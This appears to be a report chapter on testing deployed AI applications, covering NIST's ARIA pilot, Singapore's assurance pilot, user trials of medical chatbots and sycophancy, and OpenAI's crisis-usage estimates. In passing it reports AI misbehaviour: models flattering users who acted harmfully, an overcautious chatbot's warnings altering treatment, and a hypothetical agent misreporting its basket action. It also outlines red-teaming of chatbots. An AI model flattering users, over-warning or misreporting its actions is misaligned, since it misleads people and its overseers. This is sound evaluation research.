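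An automated judge's misses are more dangerous than its false alarms, because a person can read a flagged conversation and dismiss it, but nobody reads the ones the judge passes. The pharmacy could estimate the number of misses by having a pharmacist read a random sample of those conversations.

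## Tests of finished applications

Suppose the pharmacist finds in that sample that the chatbot often gives a dose without asking how strong the syrup is. The pharmacy can add a sentence to the system prompt the same day and repeat the test the next. The developer of the underlying model could do much less with the same finding, because most of its customers have no use for an instruction about syrup.

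In some ways a finished application is easier to judge than a general model. It has a specific purpose, so unhelpful answers count as failures, as dangerous ones do. It also has its own rules, which public benchmarks are unlikely to test. A pharmacy's application, for example, may be banned from recommending prescription medicines. The deployer knows roughly who will use the application and can recruit similar people as testers. But the results apply only to one version of one product, so another pharmacy would learn little from them.

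The US and Singapore have both piloted tests of finished applications. In the US, NIST gave applications artificial tasks and published some of the scores. Singapore's organisers arranged tests of real products and published the methods but no scores.

### Spoilers, recipes and trips

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on ARIA 0.1, the pilot of NIST's programme of the same name. Five organisations submitted seven applications, all text chatbots. The pilot had three scenarios. In TV Spoilers, the chatbot discusses a series without revealing anything beyond the episode the user has reached. In Meal Planner, it suggests food that fits the user's diet, and in Pathfinder, it plans trips.

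These tasks stand in for more serious risks. *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) explains that spoilers represent dangerous information, such as facts about biological materials. Meals represent worse performance for some groups of people, and trips represent falsehoods that a model states with confidence. These substitutes let ordinary volunteers take part safely, but spoilers are a doubtful substitute for dangerous information. Developers train models to refuse questions about pathogens but have little reason to train them to withhold the end of *Friends*, so a chatbot could easily be good at one and bad at the other.

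Every application went through three levels of testing. In model testing, an engineer typically ran a fixed script, with three prompts for television, eight for meals and five for travel. In red teaming, people tried to make the chatbot break its rules, for example by getting it to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. In field testing, people picked a series, diet or trip of their own and chatted until they felt they had what they needed.

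Seven annotators then labelled 508 of the resulting conversations (NIST, 2025). They mainly judged whether the application had violated a guardrail, either by releasing forbidden information or by withholding permitted information. A chatbot that refuses to discuss *Friends* at all fails this test, so an application can't score well by refusing everything, although it can on AILuminate.

The testers also filled in questionnaires. Red teamers reported how many of their attacks had worked. Field testers rated the answers for qualities such as accuracy and completeness, and said how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. NIST left that last question out of the scores, although it comes closest to measuring what people do with an answer.

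### How the scores combine

NIST converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher numbers mean more risk, and combined them in a "measurement tree". *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Individual answers are at the bottom of the tree. NIST averaged them for each question, then averaged the question scores into one score from the annotators and another from the testers. The average of those two was the score for that level of testing, and the highest of the three levels' scores was the overall score. For field testers' answers, NIST used the median (the middle value) instead of the mean.

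NIST published trees for three of the seven applications, one per scenario:

| | Trip planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing (annotators only) | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| – annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| – red teamers | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| – annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| – users | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
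| **Overall** | **2.88** | **4.29** | **6.30** |

The meal planner's score of 6.30 in model testing is the mean of five annotator scores: 9.00 for basic functionality, 7.00 for response quality, 5.33 for guardrail violations, 4.24 for out-of-date information and 5.95 for a further question about usefulness. It is also the overall score, because it is the highest score among the three levels. The mean of the three levels' scores would have been 4.16.

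Taking the highest score from any level is a sensible precaution, since a good result at one level can't hide a bad one at another. But the least reliable level can then decide the overall score. Greenberg and colleagues warn that the meal planner's high scores come from small samples. They suggest that users may have missed faults that the annotators caught, that the model may handle single scripted prompts badly, or that the script may not resemble real meal planning.

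The script gives some support to the last two explanations. Two of its eight prompts begin "Actually, this is what I meant" and would make little sense to a chatbot that received them on their own. Another is a request for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better".

The TV guide's users gave it a worse score than the annotators did, 5.00 against 3.58, although the median user strongly disagreed that it had revealed any spoilers, a score of 0.0 on that question. On helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, the median answer was the midpoint of a seven-point scale, which converts to 5.00. The chatbot may have avoided spoilers by saying too little.

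Even the gap between the users' and annotators' scores depends on the choice of average. The five user scores were 5.00, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 0.00. Their median is 5.00, but their mean is 3.33, which is lower than the annotators' score. If NIST had used the mean at this step, the field testing score would have been 3.46. The overall score would then have come from red teaming, and would have fallen from 4.29 to 3.55.

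### Why the three totals can't be compared

NIST says the applications can't be meaningfully compared because each had a different task. Greenberg and colleagues add that the scores don't yet account for measurement uncertainty. The scores are based on 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and 196 annotated sessions. Each overall score also comes from a different level of testing. Without the eight scripted prompts, the meal planner would score 3.39 and look safer than the TV guide.

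NIST did not intend the pilot as a contest, and the evaluation plan forbids participants to advertise that they took part or to make claims about their performance. The trees are most useful to the organisation that built the application, because it can trace a high score to the question that caused it. The TV guide's makers, for example, probably need to make it give users more information.

The annotators' judgments were also uncertain. Four of them made 964 risk assessments, nearly two per conversation. They found a guardrail violation in 185 cases and none in 445, and couldn't decide in 111. In the other 223, they weren't asked the question because of an earlier answer. The violation rate was between 25%, if none of the undecided cases were violations, and 40%, if all of them were.

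NIST also reports a smaller set of 267 judgments made after calibration. Amironesei's *The Role of Annotation in ARIA* describes this stage as using annotators' feedback to refine the process. The rate in this set was 18%, compared with 29% of the decided cases before calibration. The totals don't show how many individual judgments changed, and the smaller set may contain different conversations, but they show that the rate depends heavily on how annotators apply the rules. For example, one scripted prompt asks who Monica's love interests are in *Friends* without saying which episode the user has reached, so reasonable people could disagree about whether naming her husband is a spoiler.

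The annotators' score was higher than the testers' in five of the six comparisons. The two groups answered different questions, so this doesn't show that ordinary users overlook risks. NIST plans to align the questions in future.

The annotators' question about superfluous information may not distinguish between applications. The three chatbots scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 on it in field testing, and all three scored 4.69 in red teaming. Chatbots built for different tasks are unlikely to give such similar amounts of superfluous information. This question alone adds 0.6 to 0.7 points to each of the annotators' field testing scores.

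### Seventeen real products in Singapore

In February 2025, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its nonprofit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. It matched 17 deployers of AI applications with 16 specialist AI testing firms. Sixteen of the applications were already in use, though seven of those were limited to a trial version or selected users. Twelve served a company's own staff, and twelve involved a person in their normal workflow.

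Each deployer chose which risks to prioritize, and most chose the risk of inaccurate answers. *Testing Real-World Generative AI Systems*, the AI Verify Foundation's report on the pilot, says that testers seldom used standard benchmarks except to look for generally offensive or unsafe content. No public benchmark could show whether a bank's chatbot had read the bank's own documents correctly.

Changi General Hospital's application summarises medical reports and recommends when each patient should have a follow-up examination. The obvious test compares its final output with an expert's answer. The testing firm, Softserve, added two checks inside the application. One compared the facts the model extracted from the reports with the correct facts. The other ran the extracted facts through the medical guideline's decision tree, which always gives the same recommendation for the same facts, and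 compared the result with the application's recommendation.

These checks help locate a fault. If the recommendation is wrong but the facts are right, the model has misapplied the guideline. The checks can also catch a fault when the final recommendation is right. A model might count two polyps instead of three in a colonoscopy report and still recommend the right date, then make the same mistake with a patient for whom it changes the date. Simple programs can run both checks, so the hospital depends less on a language model as judge. The checks are a practical answer to the cascade problem, in which errors pass unnoticed from one component to the next.

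Changi Airport's chatbot, AskMax, answers questions from travellers, so its testers had to prepare for almost any question. One firm, PRISM Eval, made thousands of automated attempts to provoke unsafe content in six areas. Another, Guardrails AI, worked with airport staff to invent types of traveller and used a language model to write large numbers of questions for them. The testers also measured false refusals, the share of refused requests that the chatbot should have answered under its mandate and documents. For example, a filter might wrongly block a traveller's question about whether a knife can go in a suitcase. General benchmarks of excessive caution can't measure false refusals in this sense, because they aren't based on the airport's mandate.

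### What the pilot taught, and its limits

Thirteen of the 17 teams had trouble finding suitable test data. The hospital had old patient records, but experts had to relabel them before a program could use them. The AI Verify Foundation concludes that organisations underestimate how much of their experts' time testing requires. Many teams needed 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, which a pharmacy chain could probably manage.

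Experts also have to check what each score means. "Faithfulness" to a source can mean that the source supports every statement in a summary, or only that it contradicts none of them. A summary that lists an allergy the source never mentions would fail under the first meaning but might pass under the second. Most teams used language models as judges, and people usually checked a sample of the verdicts.

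Most tests were small, with a few hundred cases. If 300 cases produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, by the rule of three. In a guest article in the report, Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI writes that catching a 0.01% failure with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts. That figure is far too low, because a random sample of 10,000 prompts has only a 63% chance of containing such a failure. Reaching 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 prompts.

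The larger limitation is that IMDA and the foundation did not ask for the test results. This probably made companies easier to recruit, but it means the pilot can't show how often the applications failed or whether the tests made any of them safer. Its recommendations are practitioners' advice. They seem sensible, but nobody in the pilot compared them with an alternative.

On 7 July 2025, the organisers turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. According to the OECD's entry, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), tests last up to three months and end in a published case study or report. Taking part doesn't bring regulatory approval. To be accepted, an application must teach the organisers something new, so a pharmacy chatbot might be turned away if several others have already applied.

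That pharmacy could still use IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). These voluntary guidelines draw on the pilot and on comments from more than 60 companies. The draft kit covered four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, disclosure of data, and prompts from attackers. The Sandbox's list of risks, which comes from the kit, also includes effects on safety and health, lack of human oversight, and breaches of regulations.

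### Fine-tuning and added components

ARIA's meal planner, which ran on a fine-tuned model, had the highest overall score of the three applications. This doesn't show that fine-tuning made it riskier, because the published scores include no test of the same model before fine-tuning, and the other two applications had different jobs.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety. A system prompt or an output filter, on the other hand, can raise its safety score. A deployer's product may therefore score lower or higher than the model's published score.

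The pharmacy could measure the effect of each change by putting the same 1,200 questions to the rented model, the fine-tuned model and the complete chatbot. Suppose it counts 60, 108 and 36 violations, or 5%, 9% and 3%. Fine-tuning has nearly doubled the model's violations, but the filter catches most of them, so the chatbot's rate is lower than the rented model's. If the pharmacy later loosens the filter because it blocks parents who ask about overdoses, the rate could rise towards 9%, a risk that testing only the complete chatbot would not reveal.

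### Products that act

Only three of the 17 applications in Singapore used a language model to direct an agent, which carries out several steps towards a goal. One of them, from Checkmate, checks whether a message is a scam, so an attacker might try to get a scam labelled as genuine. The testing firm Advai knew what each step passed to the next and used this to refine its attacks. The AI Verify Foundation considers tests inside the application useful for most products but necessary for agents.

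With an agent, testers have to check what it did as well as what it wrote. If the pharmacy's chatbot reports that it has ordered the weaker syrup but puts the stronger one in the customer's basket, a tester who reads only the message will find no error. The tester has to look in the basket, and ideally also check that the agent didn't change anything else, such as the customer's address.

Neither pilot is much help to a company choosing an agent. NIST labels the three applications it scored only as A, B and C. In Singapore, some testers were reluctant to reveal their methods of attack or the internal design of the products. Singapore also added real cases to its governance framework for agents in May 2026, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library*. The framework offers guidance on deploying agents responsibly, but a buyer can't use it to look up how a particular product performed.

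Some of this secrecy is justified, because a published attack may work on the live product until somebody fixes it. But a company could report which harms its testers looked for, how many hours they spent and how many serious failures they found, without publishing any attacks.

### Tailored tests or a common standard

When deployers choose their own tests, they can concentrate on the failures that matter in their product. They can also, deliberately or not, choose tests they expect to pass. In Singapore, the deployers set the priorities and some chose their own testers. An outside firm had to carry out the tests, which helps, but it could still test the wrong things well. A common standard limits deployers' choice of tests and lets buyers compare products.

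Participants in the Singapore pilot asked for such standards so that two testers examining the same system would reach the same result. But a common scale can encourage meaningless comparisons. The AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* describes a tool that grades applications from A to E. If a hospital's summariser and an airport's chatbot were each wrong 5% of the time, they might get the same grade, although a missed polyp is far worse than a wrong gate number.

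NIST is working on both approaches. In July 2026 it announced a programme that tests models on the same secret data and scores them the same way, which it describes as a way to avoid contamination (NIST 2026). In August it published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for designing customised assessments. Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, told GovCIO Media & Research that a single number is often not enough to describe how a complex AI system performs (*NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*).

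The most promising compromise seems to be a common test for products that do the same job. Pharmacists could write a few hundred questions about doses, to be kept secret and put to every pharmacy chatbot. Each pharmacy could then add tests covering its own leaflets and ordering tool. Buyers could compare products on the common questions, knowing that these didn't cover everything. Somebody would have to pay for the common test and replace any questions that leaked.

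*Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) proposes a more ambitious project, a shared testing service called FRAME, based at Virginia State University. Schwartz and Waters both worked on ARIA's design. Thousands of people would use commercial AI systems remotely for realistic tasks and report what happened, including when they ignored an answer, corrected it or gave up. A program would run the same tasks from a script. People and a language model would both label all the results under the same rules, so researchers could see what the scripted test or the language model had missed.

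FRAME would then publish indicators that organisations could compare across settings, such as how much rework a system causes, how well it serves speakers of different dialects, and how long users spend correcting misleading answers. This design addresses two weaknesses of the ARIA pilot, which had only 19 field testers and whose scripted tasks differed from those its users chose.

Schwartz and Waters compare current evaluation to clinical trials and argue that AI also needs something like epidemiology, which follows what happens in everyday life. FRAME's test environment would be closer to a trial, because participants would know they were in a study and would work through set scenarios, with harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones. Someone working out a dose for an imaginary child may check the label more carefully than a real parent would at night, or may not check it at all. Sponsors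 would pay for the evaluations and could help design the scenarios, so FRAME would need firm rules about who may leave out awkward questions.

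## Experiments with people who use the systems

Even a pharmacy that has tested its finished chatbot thoroughly doesn't know whether parents who use it give their children the right dose. Comparing customers who used the chatbot with customers who didn't might not show the chatbot's effect, because the parents who chose it may be younger, more anxious or more patient with instructions, any of which could affect the doses they pour.

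A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning access to the chatbot at random. The two groups are then alike on average in every other respect, including those that nobody recorded. If their results differ by more than chance would explain, access to the chatbot is the likely cause.

The control group, which has no access to the system, shows how well people do without it. A benchmark can't measure this. Suppose 70% of parents with the chatbot pour the right dose of medicine. The chatbot helps if only 60% of parents with just the label do so, but it leads to more mistakes if 80% do, even if it answered 95% of the benchmark questions correctly.

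### The Oxford medical trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, made this comparison for medical advice. Their trial, led from Oxford, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. (Andrew Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks.)

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. For each scenario, they agreed on the best of five courses of action, which ranged from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms.

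The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned each to one of four groups. One group used GPT-4o, another used Llama 3 and a third used Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Participants worked through up to two scenarios each, choosing a course of action and naming the conditions they had considered. This gave 600 answers per group.

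The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the best action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
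| Participant chooses the best action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using them did so in under 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If the chatbot users succeeded about a third of the time, the control group succeeded roughly 47% of the time.

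The groups did not differ significantly in how well they chose what to do. About 43% of all answers were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate the urgency. With 600 answers per group, the trial could easily have missed a true difference smaller than about eight percentage points, so the chatbots may have helped or hurt a little.

The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% probably exaggerates how much involving people lowered accuracy. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition, which favours long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The gap was much smaller for choosing an action, where only one answer was allowed: the models alone scored 56.3% and their users up to 44.2%. That 12-point gap still matters because the choice can be between going to bed and calling an ambulance.

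### Where the information was lost

The table's second row shows that the loss happened in two steps. The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the whole scenario, but only about 69% of the time in conversation. Participants named one in their final answers even less often, by at least another 34 points.

Part of the loss in conversation came from information that users left out. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. Users mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also responded inconsistently to small differences in wording. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages. One was correctly advised to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

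The rest of the loss came from how participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants gave in their answers, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

Two cheaper kinds of test would not have predicted these results. The researchers gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while its users scored below 20% on the scenario itself. The researchers also ran 300 conversations in which a language model played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they had difficulty with different scenarios. They also varied too little. In 26 of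 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. Automated audits that rely on simulated users could miss the same failures.

The trial does not support everything its researchers have said about it. In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Rebecca Payne, the study's lead medical practitioner, warns patients that asking a language model about their symptoms "can be dangerous". That is true, but the trial doesn't show that it is more dangerous than searching the web, because the control group chose the right action no more often than participants with chatbots. Participants with chatbots were worse at naming the condition, but that matters less if a patient goes to hospital in time.

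The three models are also old. They date from 2024, and the researchers collected their data between August and October of that year.

### Has the gap narrowed?

Trials with newer models suggest that developers can reduce how much information is lost between user and model. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to five versions of a Google chatbot that assessed their real symptoms. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before giving a list of possible diagnoses.

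The researchers compared these lists with diagnoses that some participants said a clinician had given them. The interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average than the version that let the user lead. Those that asked the standard questions taught in medical training included the right diagnosis among their first five suggestions 78% of the time, compared with 72% for those that chose their own questions. That difference could be due to chance.

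This is good evidence for interviewing, but it doesn't test the other half of the Oxford result. Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's diagnosis rather than the user's conclusion, and every group used AI. The trial therefore can't show whether people understood their illness better with the chatbot than they would have with a search engine.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots that help people prepare for a doctor's appointment. The researchers work at Google, and the chatbots were built on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of the people who used a version with a structured interview, 73.8% said they felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of the control group, who used a plain chatbot on the same model. The researchers randomised 5,960 people but analysed only the 802 who had a suitable conversation, and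 fewer still answered the survey. Losing so many people after randomisation makes it less certain that the groups were still alike.

Models do not yet reliably interview patients well by default. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, sent vague opening messages to three models in July 2026. In one case, the patient mentioned only vomiting and possible food poisoning, and later revealed that they had diabetes and had skipped their insulin. Across four such cases, nine of the 12 first replies gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. When a short instruction told the models to ask questions first, none of the first replies gave such advice. Even then, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medication in its first reply.

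The study was a small demonstration with no human participants. Giving some early advice also isn't always unsafe. A pharmacy that puts such an instruction in its system prompt should still test with real parents whether the right questions come up.

Newer models look better when they have all the facts. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots underestimated the urgency of only 5.5% of psychiatric emergencies. Nearly all their other mistakes were on the side of caution. But each chatbot received one machine-written message, typically about 560 words long, that contained everything it needed, and a person in a crisis is unlikely to write a message like that.

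None of these studies repeats the Oxford comparison with current models, so it is still unknown whether the gap has narrowed. A larger trial, which compared an AI chatbot with ordinary internet search and ended in July 2025, may help. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, its registry entry from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, lists 6,360 participants, but no results appear to have been published.

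Experts also struggle to choose among a model's suggestions, so this difficulty may be harder to remove. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) analysed 736 answers that physicians gave first alone and then with a model's help. Physicians who were wrong switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time when the model was right, but those who were right abandoned their answer 35.4% of the time when the model was wrong.

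Citations made physicians trust the model more, whether or not it was right. When physicians thought a cited source supported the model's answer, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% otherwise, but they resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92% otherwise. The physicians judged the sources themselves, so some may have called a source supportive because they already believed the answer. Still, a pharmacy shouldn't assume that linking each dose to a leaflet will help parents notice a wrong dose.

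### Novices in a biology laboratory

The same gap between a model and its user can limit deliberate misuse. Language models outperform experts on some biology benchmarks, and governments and developers worry that the models could help a beginner make a dangerous virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this concern in a laboratory with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no experience of lab work.

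For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, so they had to find their own methods and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either only the internet or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off.

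The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people who could use models (5.2%) completed all three, as did five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The models may still have helped, because with so few successes the trial could detect only a large effect. If five people in the internet group succeeded, about 13 in the model group, roughly two and a half times the rate, would have had to succeed for the difference to be significant.

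Other results point to a modest benefit. Of the people with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with models than without them. In an analysis devised after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

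The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials. People in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful. People without models became more convinced that one would have helped, so a survey of their opinions would have overestimated the danger.

These findings come from beginners working alone with mid-2025 models. They are weak evidence about people with laboratory training, or about the models of late 2026, which might make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back.

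### Harms that users don't notice

People using a chatbot can usually tell whether it was pleasant and easy to use, but they may be bad judges of how it affected them. In the trial of appointment preparation, users' ratings did not correlate significantly with those of doctors who read the same conversations. A company that relied on customer satisfaction would have missed much of what the doctors saw.

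User satisfaction can be misleading when models flatter people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) first compared the replies of 11 models with those of people. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when those actions involved deception or other harm. The researchers then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 participants.

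In one experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either flattered them or did not. Those who used the flattering version rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's replies more highly and were more willing to use it again. The two groups rated their chatbots as about equally objective.

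The chatbot could produce this effect without saying anything false, so a benchmark of factual accuracy could miss it. Asking users to choose their favourite version could make the effect worse, because they would tend to choose the flattering one. But the researchers measured what people said they intended straight after a conversation, and some of them may have apologised later anyway.

Loneliness and dependence take longer to develop. Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks and sent more than 300,000 messages (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

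People who used the voice versions at first seemed less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who used text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Whichever version they used, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

The trial's design can't show whether heavy use causes loneliness. The trial randomly assigned people a version of the chatbot but not an amount of use, so lonely people may have chosen to talk to it more. Everyone had a chatbot, so there was no group to show how lonely they would have been without one. Testing for an effect of heavy use would require asking a randomly chosen group to use a chatbot less or not at all, and checking that they did.

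### Old models, acted scenarios and rare harms

Trials tend to describe models that people have stopped using. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) examined 11,628 medical publications on language models, of which only 84 were randomised trials. Among the trials that named their model, the median time between the model's release and the trial's publication was 21 months. GPT-4o was about that old when the Oxford results appeared.

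The length of trials may only partly explain why they test older models than other kinds of study do. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that 62% of the trials tested a model family that its developer had discontinued. Trials of families still in development were no further behind than other kinds of study, although there were only 22 such trials. Researchers could therefore reduce the delay by choosing the newest model when they register a trial, or by designing the trial so that they can replace the model and run it again. For example, a pharmacy could repeat its trial after each major update, using the same scenarios, recruitment method and scoring.

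Acted scenarios are another weakness. Bean and colleagues used them to avoid putting participants at risk, but acknowledge that the scenarios lack the urgency and stress of a real illness.

Trials with real patients are possible if the expected risk is low. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly offered patients at a large Chinese hospital a chatbot before their appointments, in an experiment covering more than 10,000 visits. The share of visits that ended with a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and the share that included diagnostic tests rose by 2.7 points, from 23%.

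Only 17% of the patients who received the offer used the chatbot, so these averages understate its effect on users. If the offer had no effect on the others, the whole 4.6-point fall came from that 17%, and the fall among them was 4.6/0.17, or about 27 points. This estimate applies to people who choose to use a chatbot when offered one, and the effect might be different for the other 83%.

The chatbot's caution is the likely cause. It attached warnings to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Those warnings would raise its score on many safety benchmarks, but in the hospital they seem to have changed patients' treatment. Patients with access to the chatbot reported less satisfaction and less intention to follow their doctor's advice. Chen and colleagues found no sign of worse health in the short term, but couldn't tell whether patients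 were better off overall, since some of the missing prescriptions may have been needed.

Even 10,000 visits are too few to detect an increase in rare harms. Suppose a serious dosing accident happens to one family in 10,000 without the chatbot and two in 10,000 with it. For rare events, a trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference needs about 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂)/(p₁ − p₂)² people in each group, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. In this example, that is 7.85 × 0.0003/0.0001², or about 235,000 families in each group. A pharmacy could instead measure a more common error, such as pouring the wrong amount of coloured water, but would then have to assume how often that error leads to harm with real medicine.

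Some trials would be wrong to run at any size. No ethics committee should let researchers assign suicidal teenagers to a chatbot suspected of encouraging self-harm, or ask beginners to make a dangerous virus. Hong and colleagues instead had participants produce a virus used in gene therapy. Researchers also protect people by leaving them out. Tan and colleagues excluded anyone who was pregnant or had a known mental health disorder. That was a reasonable precaution, but people in both groups can still use ordinary chatbots.

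## Systems in use and reported incidents

Researchers exclude some people from trials, but those people still use chatbots, and developers keep records of what they type. These records show real illnesses and quarrels, on a scale no trial can match. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so a harm to one user in 100,000 would have affected 8,000 people a week. But people tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, so developers need a way to study the records without having staff read them.

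### Classification, grouping and minimum counts

The usual method is to have language models do most of the reading instead of people. If the pharmacy used it on a year of its chatbot's conversations, a model would answer fixed questions about each one, such as what it was about and whether the customer seemed distressed, and write a short description without names or addresses. Another program would convert each description into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and use these to sort the descriptions into groups. A model would then summarise each group, and the pharmacist would see something like "parents asking about fever at night, 3,100 conversations".

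A very small group can still identify someone, for example if only one customer asked about a certain rare disease and mentioned being the mayor. The program therefore hides any group below a minimum number of people or conversations. Clio, the tool Anthropic uses for such studies, applies such a minimum.

The minimum group size protects privacy but hides rare failures. Suppose the pharmacy sets it at 50 customers, and the chatbot gave 12 families a dose for the wrong syrup. Those conversations would either be left out of the results or end up in the large group about fever, whose summary might not mention syrup. Only if somebody thought of it could the pharmacy still count them, by adding a question about syrup strength to the first step.

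### OpenAI's weekly figures

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates of how many people show signs of crisis or dependence when they use ChatGPT:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning, intent or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

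The two figures for suicide use different definitions. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers suicidal thoughts and implicit signs.

The Decoder multiplied the shares by 800 million users and got about 560,000 people a week for the first row and 1.2 million for each of the others. These add up to nearly 3 million, but some people show more than one sign, so the total is between 1.2 million and 3 million.

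The 0.15% is a share of weekly users, but heise online's *ChatGPT* gives it as a share of conversations and calculates that 1.2 million conversations a week concern suicide and self-harm. The share of conversations could be much lower, because a person who has one alarming conversation and 30 ordinary ones counts fully in the share of users. The weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly share would still be 0.15% if the same people showed signs every week, but 52 times as high, or 7.8%, if they were different people each week.

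To find these users, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs, checked them with outside mental health experts, and used an automated system to flag conversations. For something this rare, a tiny rate of false alarms can change the estimate completely. In a group of 100,000 users, any of these invented cases would produce 70 flagged users, or 0.07%:

- 85 users have symptoms, and the system finds 68 of them and wrongly flags 2 others;
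- 50 users have symptoms, and the system finds 40 of them and wrongly flags 30 others;
- 10 users have symptoms, and the system finds 8 of them and wrongly flags 62 others.

The system finds 80% of the real cases in each example, and even in the last one it wrongly flags only 0.06% of healthy users. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and says it has to tolerate some false alarms to find enough of the real cases. It gives no error range for the estimates and warns that they may change materially as its methods improve, so they are best read as rough orders of magnitude.

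The system can also miss people whose distress shows only gradually. In May 2026, OpenAI described "safety summaries" meant to help ChatGPT recognise risks whose signs are spread across many messages. So far, they cover only self-harm and harm to others. The summaries are a product change, not a new count of users. The October 2025 shares are now more than a year old, and both ChatGPT and its users have changed since then.

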